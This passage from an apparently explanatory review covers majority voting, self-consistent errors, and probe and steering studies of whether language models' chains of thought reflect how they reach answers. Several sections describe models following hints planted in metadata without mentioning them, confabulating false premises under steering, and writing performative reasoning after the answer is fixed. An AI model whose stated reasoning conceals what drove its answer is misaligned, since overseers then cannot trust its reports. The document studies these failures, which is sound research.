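In *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the models are much smaller. The researchers tested the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 0.5B and Gemma 3 1B, each at 16 bits per parameter and compressed to 4 bits. They compared one answer made of the most likely tokens with a vote over five samples, on 200 questions from GSM8K and 200 from MATH-500. The last two columns give the share of questions on which the vote corrected a wrong single answer or replaced a right one:

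| Model | Question set | One answer | Vote over five | Corrected | Spoiled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | GSM8K | 39.0% | 40.5% | 12.0% | 10.5% |
| | MATH-500 | 18.0% | 19.5% | 6.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, compressed | GSM8K | 20.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 8.5% |
| | MATH-500 | 12.5% | 9.5% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | GSM8K | 37.5% | 44.5% | 11.0% | 4.0% |
| | MATH-500 | 22.5% | 28.0% | 9.0% | 3.5% |
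| Gemma 3 1B, compressed | GSM8K | 15.0% | 17.5% | 7.0% | 4.5% |
| | MATH-500 | 10.0% | 12.0% | 5.0% | 3.0% |

Voting helped overall in seven of the eight cases. In the eighth, it replaced 14 right answers with wrong ones and corrected 8. That difference could easily be due to chance, and Yang and colleagues ran each experiment only once. The finding that voting often replaced right answers, even where it helped overall, is more reliable.

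Five votes are very few for models whose answers vary this much. Uncompressed Qwen gave an average of 3.8 different answers in five samples, and on 72% of questions the winning answer had at most two votes. Such narrow wins accounted for 80–90% of the spoiled answers across the models, and in 42–67% of the spoiled cases the right answer was among the five but lost. More samples would help where the right answer is really the model's most common one, but not where the model strongly prefers a wrong answer. Yang and colleagues expect a larger vote to spoil fewer answers, but did not test one.

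### Deciding when to vote

An ideal rule would answer each question once and vote only where voting corrects a wrong answer. For compressed Qwen on MATH-500, a single answer is right on 12.5% of questions and voting corrects another 4.0%, so this rule would score 16.5%, which is 174% of the 9.5% scored by always voting. It would use only 23% of the computation because it would rarely vote. Across all the comparisons, the ideal rule reached 109–174% of the accuracy of always voting with 23–30% of the computation.

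Nobody can use this ideal rule in practice, because it needs the answer key to know when the vote will help. Some of its advantage must also come from chance differences between the single answer and the vote. For example, if someone tosses two coins to answer a yes-or-no question, each toss is right half the time. A rule that picks the correct toss whenever there is one is right 75% of the time, even though neither toss contains any information about the answer.

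Yang and colleagues also built practical rules for deciding when to skip voting. One used the average gap between the most likely and second most likely tokens in the single answer. Another combined 12 features, including the model's uncertainty and the length of the question. For each model, they pooled the two question sets and chose the rule and threshold that skipped the most votes while keeping at least 98% of the accuracy of always voting. The chosen rules skipped 45–99% of the votes, cut compute (measured in answers generated) by 36–79%, and kept 98.1–98.8% of the accuracy.

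The usable rules saved computation but did not beat always voting. Their benefit depended on how well the model did without voting. Uncompressed Gemma scored 30.0% by answering once and 36.3% by always voting, and its rule scored about 35.8% while voting on only 55% of questions. Uncompressed Qwen kept 95% of always-voting's accuracy by answering once, so its rule had little accuracy to gain. The estimates of how much accuracy the rules kept are uncertain, with intervals that reach down to 76–86%, and the researchers chose each threshold on the same questions they used to report the result.

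Bahuguna's attempts had similar results. One rule drew eight samples, accepted their most common answer if at least six agreed, and otherwise voted over 64 samples. For both models, it scored within 0.2 points of always voting over 64, and it used an average of 40 samples for Qwen and 46 for Llama. Another rule used the model's average uncertainty over the whole chain and did no better. The chains averaged about 600 tokens, so this figure mostly measured how predictable the prose was and contained little information about the answer. Bahuguna also reported some success in estimating the best number of samples from the first few, but later marked the result as unsupported because it held in at most 14 of 20 repeat runs.

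### The same model with reasoning on and off

Whether majority voting works depends on how scattered a model's wrong answers are. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) measured how reasoning affects this scatter, mainly by running Qwen3 8B and 32B with reasoning mode on and off. Each model has the same parameters in both modes, so differences in training or size can't explain the results. The 1,171 questions came from five sets, and the models answered each one eight times.

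Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same question, picked at random, are identical. Suppose six of eight samples are wrong, with four of them answering 10 and two answering 17. There are 6 × 5 = 30 ordered ways to pick two wrong answers, and in 4 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 14 of them the answers match, which gives 47%. A second measure was the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right. These are the results for the 8B model, in percent:

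| Question set | Wrong answers match, reasoning off | Reasoning on | Mostly wrong questions, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 37.9 | 50.9 | 11.4 | 3.4 |
| AIME | 14.1 | 26.3 | 79.8 | 17.0 |
| AMC (an easier mathematics contest) | 21.8 | 25.3 | 30.5 | 6.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 65.0 | 77.1 | 47.0 | 33.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (up to ten options) | 60.1 | 74.8 | 21.4 | 15.0 |

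With reasoning on, the model made fewer errors, but those errors matched more often. The 32B model showed the same two changes on all five sets. The errors might match for other reasons if a reasoning model fails mainly on harder questions, so Althoubi repeated the comparison using only questions on which both modes had made at least two errors. Nine of the ten comparisons had enough such questions, and in all nine, errors again matched more often with reasoning on. Many of the individual differences are uncertain, and both models belong to one family, so the main evidence is the consistency of the pattern.

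Althoubi also points out that reasoning cut the 8B model's number of different answers on MATH-500 from 522 to 339. This is weaker evidence, because a model that makes fewer errors would give fewer different answers even if its errors were as varied as before.

The two changes have opposite effects on voting. Matching errors are harder to outvote, but voting has to overcome them on fewer questions. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples raised the accuracy of Qwen3 8B from 94.8% to 96.4% with reasoning on, and from 84.4% to 89.4% with it off. Voting removed slightly less than a third of the errors in both cases, so the second gain is larger mainly because there were more errors to remove.

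At least on this question set, a single answer with reasoning on was more accurate than a vote over eight answers with it off (94.8% against 89.4%). It also used fewer tokens, about 5,300 per question compared with 9,600 for the eight shorter answers combined. Althoubi reports these figures but doesn't make this comparison.

### Weighting the votes

Giving more weight to samples in which the model seems more confident did not improve accuracy in a 2022 test by Wang and colleagues. They weighted each chain by its probability, adjusted for length, and PaLM 540B scored 74.1% on GSM8K, compared with 74.4% for plain voting. The chains' probabilities were so similar that the weights hardly mattered.

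Althoubi tested seven weighted voting methods on eight models from 7B to 32B (counting Qwen3 with reasoning on and off as two models) and five question sets, for a total of 280 combinations. Six of the methods used one signal each, such as token probabilities, answer length or the number of hedging words, and the seventh combined all six. At the usual 5% significance threshold, about 14 of the 280 combinations would appear to beat plain voting by chance even if none of the methods worked, so Althoubi corrected for the number of tests. Only five combinations beat plain voting before the correction, and none did after it.

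The signals may still contain information. Weighted and plain voting picked the same answer 98.5% of the time, which left few cases where one could beat the other. Where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time, so weighting may help slightly. But there is little evidence here that weights can correct a vote in which most samples are wrong. Althoubi did not test methods that discard doubtful samples before the vote.

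In the combined method for Qwen3 8B, a high probability for the answer token counted in an answer's favour when reasoning was off and against it when reasoning was on. A weight that works in one mode could therefore make results worse in the other.

### Agreement as a sign of correctness

How well agreement between samples distinguishes right answers from wrong ones depends heavily on the questions. Althoubi measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had more agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is chance. For Qwen3 8B on MATH-500, the figure was 92% with reasoning on and 95% with it off. On GPQA Diamond, it was 74% in both modes for Qwen3 8B and 61% for Gemma 3 12B.

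Part of the reason is that answers to open mathematics questions rarely match by accident, whereas four-choice answers often do. Lucky guesses also limit how well agreement can identify right answers on multiple-choice tests. Gemma 3 12B was right on 38.6% of the GPQA Diamond samples. If it reliably answers some questions and guesses at random among the four options on the rest, it reliably answers (0.386 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 18% of them, and more than half of its right answers are luck. No signal from the model can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so by Althoubi's calculation even a perfect signal would reach only 73.5%. Gemma's 61% is still poor, but less poor compared with that limit than with 100%.

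Bahuguna's results on the same questions are worse. When at least three quarters of the samples agreed, Qwen2.5 7B was right 52.5% of the time, compared with 33.9% when fewer than half agreed, so agreement was a sign of correctness but not a reliable one. For Llama 3 8B the figures were 28.6% and 30.4%, so agreement was no sign of correctness. Althoubi suggests that reasoning causes this failure by concentrating errors, but neither of Bahuguna's models is a reasoning model, so the failure must have another cause, which Bahuguna does not identify.

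A stronger model does not solve the problem. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 samples per question, collected by 53 students for a course, from three models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family (sizes undisclosed). When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples on a GPQA Diamond question agreed, the answer was wrong 48% of the time. Across all its GPQA Diamond questions, the most common answer was wrong 52% of the time, so answers with high agreement were only slightly more likely to be right. A few of the questions seem to have faulty answer keys, so some right answers may have been counted as wrong.

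Some of this agreement was unrelated to the content of the answers. Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini chose the same content in every order on only 35% of them. It also chose option D about 16% of the time, regardless of which answer was listed there. A preference for certain letters affects every sample, so voting will not average it out. Shuffling the options between samples would at least stop the preference from always favouring the same answer.

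### Errors that appear in every sample

In the extreme case, a model repeats the same error every time, which Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a self-consistent error in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took the model's most likely answer to a question and sampled 15 more. They counted a self-consistent error if the first answer was wrong and the other 15 all had the same meaning as the first. The questions came from the science dataset SciQ and the trivia dataset TriviaQA and needed short factual answers, so the results are not directly about long chains of thought.

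Tan and colleagues compared Llama models from 1B to 70B and Qwen2.5 models from 3B to 72B. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about the same number of self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Repeated sampling can therefore expose a smaller share of a larger model's errors.

Tan and colleagues then tested several ways of detecting errors. These are the results on SciQ for two small instruction-tuned models, again as the chance of telling a randomly chosen right answer from a randomly chosen wrong one:

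| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B, repeated errors | Llama 3.1 8B, varying errors | Qwen2.5 7B, repeated errors | Qwen2.5 7B, varying errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disagreement between samples | 46% | 88% | 48% | 82% |
| The model's own verdict on its answer | 63% | 76% | 62% | 76% |
| Probe of the model's activations | 79% | 92% | 83% | 89% |
| Probes of this model and a second one | 87% | 94% | 84% | 91% |

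The result in the first row is almost inevitable, because the researchers selected the repeated errors for their lack of disagreement. Right answers sometimes vary a little, so a detector that looks for disagreement can rate them as more doubtful than these errors, which explains the scores below 50%. The other rows are more informative, as those three detectors also did worse on repeated errors but stayed above chance. A detector based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens sometimes fell below chance. For Qwen2.5 7B, it scored 66% on varying errors but 46% on repeated ones.

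The method in the last row uses a second model, which reads the first model's answer while a probe examines the second model's activations. This helps because different models often repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. But Ding found more overlap on hard science questions. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 (size undisclosed) were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 15 cases, about twice the rate expected by chance. Agreement from a second model therefore doesn't prove that an answer is right, though the check is still useful.

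### Many chains behind one answer

Wang and colleagues argue for voting on the grounds that several different ways of thinking have reached the same answer. Similarly, two people who calculate a bill separately and get the same total have good reason to trust it. This argument holds only if the chains actually produced the answers. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models, including Qwen2.5 7B, mostly kept the answer they had favoured before writing a chain. In such cases, 40 chains are closer to one preference repeated 40 times, and their agreement shows that the preference is stable.

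Majority voting also counts only the final answers, so a right answer reached by wrong steps counts as much as one reached by sound steps. It cannot remove an influence that every sample shares. On easy science questions, Gemma 3 4B nearly always switched to a wrong answer planted in the metadata and almost never mentioned the hint. If it did the same under repeated sampling, voting would almost always return the planted answer, and hardly any of the chains would mention the hint.

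One result suggests that the text of the chain does matter. Bahuguna took samples from Qwen2.5 7B whose answers differed from the most common answer to the same question, and measured the probability of the answer letter at the point where the model wrote it. Typically, that letter was more than 700 million times as probable as the next best option. So even when a model's 64 samples are split between B and C, each sample typically ends with almost all the probability on one letter. Bahuguna infers that the answer was fixed earlier in the chain, and that answers differ between samples because the chains differ.

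So the chain as a whole matters, but its reasoning may not. If a chain ends with a sentence such as "the remaining energy is 4 eV, which is option C", the model only has to copy the letter. It would then give C with near-certainty whether the earlier steps had led it to C or it had favoured C from the start of that chain.

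## Measurements inside the model

A reader can't tell from a chain of thought whether the model already favoured its final answer before it wrote the first word. Researchers who can download a model's parameters can look for further evidence by recording and changing the numbers that the model computes at every token.

### Activations, probes and steering

A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, which every layer updates. The list at a particular token and layer is called an activation. It contains 2,560 numbers in Qwen3.5 4B and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. A single number rarely means much, but a pattern across many may indicate, for example, that a sentence is implausible.

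Researchers use probes to detect patterns in a model's activations that indicate some property. In the simplest kind, they average the activations from cases that have the property and subtract the average from cases that lack it. The result is a direction, and a new activation scores higher the more closely it points that way. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for "yes" and (1, 2) for "no". The direction is then (2, −1). Cosine similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. On this scale, a new activation of (4, 1) scores 0.76 and one of (1, 3) scores −0.14, so the first is more likely to be a "yes".

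A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. For example, a probe could perhaps detect whether a problem mentions boxes or bags, which doesn't affect the number of pens. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers steer it by adding the probe's direction to its activations while it runs, and check whether its behaviour changes. Even if it does, the written steps may misdescribe how the model used the information, so researchers still have to compare them with the intervention's results.

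### Predicting the answer before the chain

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for signs that instruction-tuned models settle on an answer first and write the reasons afterwards. They used yes-or-no questions of four kinds: whether a sentence contains an anachronism (such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima), whether a statement about the order of three objects is right, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible. For each model and kind of question, they did the following:

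1. They gave the model four solved examples and a new question, followed by "Let's think step by step:", and recorded the activation at the colon, the last token before the chain.
2. They let the model write its chain and noted whether its final answer meant yes or no.
3. From 500 questions, they averaged the activations that came before a "yes" and those that came before a "no", and took the difference.
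4. On 500 new questions, they scored each activation by its cosine similarity to that difference and checked how well the scores predicted the model's answers.

The answers "yes" and "no" appeared at random under the letters A and B, so a preference for a letter could not help the probe. The table gives the chance that the probe scored a randomly chosen "yes" case higher than a randomly chosen "no" case at each model's best layer, where a useless probe would get 0.5.

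| Model | Anachronisms | Order of objects | Social norms | Sport |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.988 | 0.707 | 0.993 | 0.808 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 | 0.688 | 0.996 | 0.924 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.996 | 0.690 | 0.998 | 0.903 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.000 | 0.778 | 0.998 | 0.961 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 | 0.878 | 0.996 | 0.956 |

These probes apparently detect which answer the model leans toward, not just which answer is correct. Qwen2.5 1.5B got only 67.2% of the anachronism questions right with a chain of thought. A probe that detected only whether a sentence contained an anachronism would have mispredicted many of the model's wrong answers and could hardly have reached 0.988.

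Cox and colleagues attribute the lower prediction scores on questions about the order of objects to the chain, since chains improved accuracy most on those questions and the models presumably worked out the answer while writing. This explanation fits the averages over all five models but not the differences between them. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from its chains on these questions (from 65.4% to 89.6%), yet its answers were the easiest to predict. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing, and its answers were the hardest to predict. It was right only about 62% of the time with or without a chain, and the researchers sampled the answers with some randomness, so part of the difficulty may be that weaker models answer erratically.

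A predictable answer can still depend on the chain. Cox and colleagues found that replacing the chain with three dots changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question type. But it changed 52% of Gemma 2 9B's answers about sport, even though the probe had predicted them with a score of 0.956. On those questions, what the probe detected was often not yet the answer the model would give if it had to answer at once.

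The models could also change an answer that probes could read from the start. On the anachronisms task, where the probes were nearly perfect, the models changed 52–78% of their answers when given a chain of thought that GPT-5 had edited to imply the opposite answer.

### Steering the answer and the reasons

Cox and colleagues tested whether the direction also influences the answer. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and added or subtracted the direction at every token after the prompt, at strengths from 2 to 20. As a control, they added random directions of the same length at right angles to the probe's. They needed this control because adding any direction strongly enough disrupts a model, and a model reduced to guessing between yes and no will change about half its answers.

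The probe's direction changed more answers than random directions did for every model and type of question. The gap was widest for Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, mainly because random directions changed fewer of these larger models' answers. The paper plots these rates but doesn't list them.

The written reasons often changed too. In one case, Gemma or Qwen had to judge whether a sentence about Lionel Messi shooting a free throw was plausible. The steered model wrote that Messi is a basketball player and called the sentence plausible. Cox and colleagues call it confabulation when the model invents a false premise that supports the new answer. In other cases, the premises stayed true but the conclusion did not follow from them. Gemma 2 2B wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement "Limes is the cheapest".

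Those two patterns are the paper's main findings about the text, but chains with both faults were more common than chains with either alone. GPT-5-mini (size undisclosed) judged a random sample of 200 steered chains. It labelled 47 as confabulation, 40 as true premises with a conclusion that did not follow, 108 as having both faults, and 5 as having neither. Some of the 108 were incoherent, as one would expect from strong steering. When GPT-5-mini labelled the same 200 chains again, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time.

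The steering results are good evidence that the direction affects the answer, but weaker evidence that the answer was fixed before the model started writing. Cox and colleagues kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so the steering could have acted directly on the last few tokens. The chain about limes looks very much like an example of this. In the chain about Messi, steering could instead have changed the content of the reasons, which then led to the answer. The researchers acknowledge that separating these possibilities would require switching the steering off before the final answer, which they did not try.

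They also tested one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. On anachronisms, its probe scored above 0.9, but steering changed barely more answers than steering in random directions. Jia and Mu likewise found that a direction could predict Gemma 2 9B's behaviour without controlling it.

### A readable answer may be the next word

In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) point out a different problem with probes that read activations in the middle of a chain. When a model compares several candidate answers, it writes their names, and its activations just before each name must contain the information needed to produce it. A probe may therefore read the answer correctly only because the model is about to mention it.

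Their control is to train two probes on the same activations, one for the candidate that the model will name next and one for its final answer. They applied both at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, provided it had not yet named the right one. The next name and the final answer therefore always differed. The questions came from DecisionDepth, a set of artificial puzzles with several candidates each, and the researchers kept only chains that ended in the right answer. Both models wrote ordinary chains with their reasoning mode off:

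| Model | Next candidate | By guessing | Final answer | By guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 96.6% | 23.4% | 22.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.7% | 24.4% | 24.0% | 19.2% |

The final answer was barely readable at these points, if at all. In Qwen3.5 4B, the probe for the final answer was right 18.2% of the time sixteen tokens before the conclusion first named it, 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before. Two tokens after the name, accuracy fell to 38.9%. One token before the name, the probe was mostly detecting the next word, so testing only there would have wrongly suggested that the model had already settled on an answer.

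When Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the right answer to Qwen's activations, the probe detected it even at a tenth of full strength. This suggests that the probe didn't fail to find an answer just because it was too weak. The model might still represent its answer in a form this probe can't detect.

Han and colleagues then found a case where the probe predicted the final answer much better than the next option the chain would mention. Qwen3 8B answered MMLU questions with its reasoning mode on, and the probe could use all the activations so far instead of just one. It beat a baseline that always guessed the most common letter by 63 percentage points for the final answer and by 23 points for the next option mentioned. Before the chain had mentioned any option, the probe already beat the baseline by 40 points for the final answer. On the 102 questions the model got wrong,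 the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the right one 11.5% of the time.

An exploratory run with Qwen3.5 4B on MMLU gave a result in the same direction, so a difference between models can't fully explain the results. The questions, positions, type of probe and reasoning mode also changed. Han and colleagues tried to separate these factors, but their probes for the next mention did not train properly on the puzzles under the new procedure.

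They also tried steering, but it failed a basic check. Pushing the activations towards a different candidate at the point where the model wrote its answer changed none of 400 answers, so the experiment can't support a conclusion either way. In an exploratory test, they replaced the whole activation just before one name with the activation from just before another. The model then wrote the second name 70% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of these cases, so an activation can evidently control the next name without controlling the final answer.

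Cox and colleagues' finding that many answers are predictable before the chain still holds, because they recorded activations at the colon before the chain, where the next token is normally the beginning of a sentence and not an answer. The evidence that the direction affects the answer also holds. But these results don't show that the model has already decided before the chain. For example, Gemma 2 9B's answers about sport were predictable before the chain but often changed without it.

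### Easy and hard questions in larger models

How early the answer becomes readable also depends on the question's difficulty. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked the answer through long chains from DeepSeek-R1 (671B) and GPT-OSS 120B in three ways. They trained probes that combine activations from all the tokens so far, because probes on single tokens did little better than guessing. They cut the chain short and made the model answer. They also gave the partial chain to a model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash (size undisclosed), and asked whether the text had indicated an answer yet.

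On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while the judge could identify the answer only later. On the graduate-level questions of GPQA Diamond, all three started near chance accuracy and improved together. Boppana and colleagues call the MMLU pattern performative because the model's text continues to read as if the answer were undecided.

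The measure was the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the judge's accuracy grew over the chain, where 0 means that they grew at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. The two benchmarks differed much less for GPT-OSS 120B, with 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA Diamond.

In one example, DeepSeek-R1 answered a multiple-choice question about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe assigned more than 90% probability to option B from the first step, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. In another example, about a line of Python code, the probe initially ranked the correct answer for Python 2 highest. At step 38 the chain began to discuss the differences in Python 3, and the probe's top-ranked answer changed at about the same time.

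Part of the gap on MMLU arises because the probe always chose a letter, while the judge could decline to name an answer and was instructed not to work it out. A careful chain that considers every option before concluding will look performative by this measure, even if the model would have changed its mind on finding a problem. The forced answers and an early-stopping experiment are better evidence that the remaining text was often unnecessary. In the experiment, Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1's chains once the probe's confidence reached 95% and used the probe's answer. On MMLU, this saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy.

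The researchers also compared DeepSeek-R1 with models distilled from it on MMLU. For the 1.5B model, the probe's accuracy was close to chance at the start and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain. For the 7B, 14B and 32B models, accuracy followed a similar pattern and rose late. It became high quickly only for the full 671B model. The same question is harder for a smaller model, so these results fit the finding that small models need their steps more often. However, the full model learned to reason through reinforcement learning and the others through distillation, so size may not explain all of the difference.

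### Moving features into a run without a chain

In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein transferred parts of activations between two runs of the same model, using the base models Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B on GSM8K problems. This group is different from the two mentioned earlier whose first author is also called Chen.

The researchers trained sparse autoencoders to divide activations into parts. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature will have a recognisable meaning. The researchers ran each problem once after three examples with worked steps and once with no examples. They then copied some features from the run with examples into the run without them and measured how the probability of the right answer changed.

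In the 2.8B model, copying features usually raised the answer's probability. With the larger of two dictionaries, copying just two features made the answer about 25 times as probable (an increase of more than 3.2 in the natural logarithm of its probability). In the 70M model, the effects varied widely and were often harmful. Chen and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompts produce more useful internal features, but only in large enough models.

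The paper doesn't report how many problems either model could solve. Pythia-2.8B probably solved very few, since GPT-3 6.7B, which is more than twice its size, solved only 2.4% of GSM8K problems after examples with steps in Wei and colleagues' tests. A 25-fold increase may therefore mean the right answer's probability rose from one in 100,000 to one in 4,000. This would be a real effect on the model's output, but the model would still almost never answer correctly.

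The effect also probably has little to do with reasoning. Chen and colleagues took the activations from the second layer at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The run without a chain also lacked the three examples, so the copied features could have carried information about the format, such as that a number should follow. A run with three answer-only examples would have controlled for this.

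Copying features at random often worked better than copying those that differed most between the two runs. The researchers infer that the useful information is spread over many features, but it may also be that these features don't isolate what matters. The experiment shows that something in the activations after the longer prompt affects the answer's probability in the 2.8B model, but not that the written steps reflect the model's reasoning.

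### How each step affects the answer's score

In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) altered steps, as in the experiments on planted errors, but measured the scores behind the answer. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. The researchers measured the margin between the highest-scoring right token and the highest-scoring wrong one, and calculated the percentage lost after they altered a step. If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the loss is 75%. A negative loss means the alteration made the model more confident in the right answer.

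This can reveal an effect too small to change the answer. The paper also divides each margin by a constant for the model, to make models with different ranges of scores comparable. The constant doesn't affect the result, though, because it divides both margins and cancels out.

They tested Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and Gemma 2 9B on GSM8K, on the invented-category problems of Saparov and He, and on a task of closing brackets in the right order. The average losses on GSM8K were 97%, 96% and 61%. On the invented categories they were 21%, 84% and −52%. (The paper's running text swaps the values for Llama and DeepSeek-Coder, but its two tables agree.)

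The paper's best-known claim is that a step's effect on the answer fades beyond a "reasoning horizon" at 70–85% of the chain. By its own definition, however, the horizon is the step with the largest average effect, not the point where the effect vanishes. The measured positions also vary more than the claim suggests:

| Task | Steps | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Gemma 2 9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
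| GSM8K | 8 | step 6 (75%) | step 5 (63%) | step 6 (75%) |
| Brackets | 12 | step 11 (92%) | step 11 (92%) | step 9 (75%) |
| Invented categories | 16 | step 16 (100%) | step 16 (100%) | step 11 (69%) |

Only three of the nine positions lie between 70% and 85%. In two cases the last step had the largest effect, so no later steps remained over which the effect could fade. These results don't support a general rule of cutting off the last 15–30% of a chain, which Ye and colleagues suggest as a use of the horizon.

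The design makes it hard to measure the effect of any one step. After altering a step, the researchers deleted all later steps, so the margin could fall because of the error or because of the missing steps. The last step of a GSM8K solution normally states the answer, and deleting it could by itself explain a large drop in the margin. Conversely, the paper acknowledges that a late step may seem unimportant because the earlier steps already contain enough to answer.

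Gemma's negative loss on the invented categories is the basis for the claim that its chain is a rationalisation that interferes with an answer it already has, but the wording of the alterations may be a simpler explanation. The paper's example changes "every wumpus is a zumpus" to "no wumpus is a zumpus", and the right answer in its example problem is "False". If negative wording pushes Gemma towards "False", such an alteration would raise its confidence in the right answer whether or not it had used the chain.

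In the bracket task, a probe of Gemma's activations correctly predicted the number of open brackets 82% of the time, although Gemma got none of the answers right. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model has the information but fails to use it. However, they took the activations at the end of each step, just after the text states the number of open brackets, as in "stack depth is 2", so the probe may have read only that number.

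### Making a model unlearn a step

Deleting a step from a chain doesn't remove the knowledge behind it. If a model is deciding whether an ice cube floats and someone deletes the step "ice is less dense than water", the model can still use the same fact stored in its parameters. Tutek and colleagues' forgetting test instead changes the parameters by training the model to make the words of the step less probable. If the model's answer without a chain then changes, the model probably relied on what it had stored about that step.

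Many of the chains that failed to mention a hint in Zaman and Srivastava's experiments passed this test. A pass is evidence that a step expresses something the model uses to answer. It can't show that the model used the written sentence, because the model answers the second time without a chain. A chain could pass even if the model chose its answer before writing the chain, as long as the reasons it wrote down were the ones it relied on.

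The test also depends on how precisely the training removes a single fact. If forgetting the density of ice damages everything the model knows about water, a changed answer is weak evidence that the model relied on that step. Researchers therefore need to check that answers to related and unrelated questions stay the same. An unchanged answer is also hard to interpret, because the model may know several facts that each lead to the answer, and the test removes only one at a time.

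### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) gives three conditions for a faithful chain. Under these conditions, the information that determines the answer must pass from the prompt to the answer through the chain.

- A chain is sufficient if it determines the answer. Formally, H(A | C) is low, where H is entropy, the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the chain is known. It is 0 bits if the answer is certain and 2 bits if four options are equally likely.
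- It is complete if, once the chain is known, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer. Formally, I(P; A | C) is close to 0, where I is the amount by which knowing P would reduce the remaining uncertainty.
- It is necessary if it is load-bearing, so that changing the chain changes the answer.

Suppose a model writes "12 − 5 = 7 pens left" and answers 7. The chain is sufficient, but it is not necessary if the model worked out 7 directly from the question. If the model writes the same chain but answers 10 because the prompt says an expert chose 10, the chain is incomplete, since it leaves out the expert's choice.

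Jia and colleagues measure sufficiency by having another model predict the answer from the chain. They use two methods for the other two conditions. In the first, they block the model's access to either the prompt or the chain while it answers, and measure how much the probabilities shift. In the second, they calculate how sensitive the answer is to tiny changes in the activation representing each input token, then compare the totals for the prompt and the chain.

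Jia and colleagues checked these measures on GPQA questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four models used as judges classified 89.4% of Qwen3 8B's chains as acknowledging the hint's influence, compared with 54.3% for a 14B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3 8B also scored as more faithful on the measures based on entropy and sensitivity. Blocking the chain produced a smaller shift for Qwen3 8B, which would make it the less faithful model, so Jia and colleagues consider that measure of necessity unreliable. The check is weak evidence for any of the measures because it compares only two models, and a measure unrelated to faithfulness would rank them correctly half the time.

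The definition of completeness also does not rule out an important kind of omission. Suppose an expert's opinion leads a model to write that three boxes hold fifteen pens and that taking away five leaves ten. This chain determines the answer, so the prompt adds nothing and the chain counts as complete. If altering the chain would also change the answer, the chain is necessary too, and it meets all three conditions without mentioning the expert. Lewis-Lim and colleagues and Zaman and Srivastava found similar chains, in which the hint affects the answer through the stated reasons. The three conditions establish that the answer depends on the chain, but not that the chain truthfully describes what shaped the answer.

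Jia and colleagues also tried to make chains more faithful through reinforcement learning. In one experiment, Gemma 3 1B solved arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong hints and seldom mentioned them. Four modified training methods made the model mention them more often. The most successful method let only the chain's tokens directly affect the parameter updates, and it also improved accuracy when the hint was wrong.

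A "mention" means only that the hinted number appears in the chain. Since three quarters of the hints were correct, a chain that ignored the hint and did the arithmetic properly would usually count as mentioning it. A second experiment provides better evidence. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics without hints and added wrong hints afterwards. The modified method did not make the model follow these hints less often. But among the answers that followed a hint, explicit acknowledgements became rarer during ordinary training and held steady under the modified method.

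## Errors in reasoning that nobody has altered

Most chains of thought that people read come from ordinary prompts, and nobody has altered them. Researchers can grade the steps in these chains, and this can reveal a wrong step even when the final answer is right.

### Right answers with flawed steps

In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, Advani (2026) collected 10,734 reasoning chains from three instruction-tuned models. The questions came from GSM8K, the school science set ARC, and HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Advani concluded that 50–69% of the models' right answers rested on flawed reasoning.

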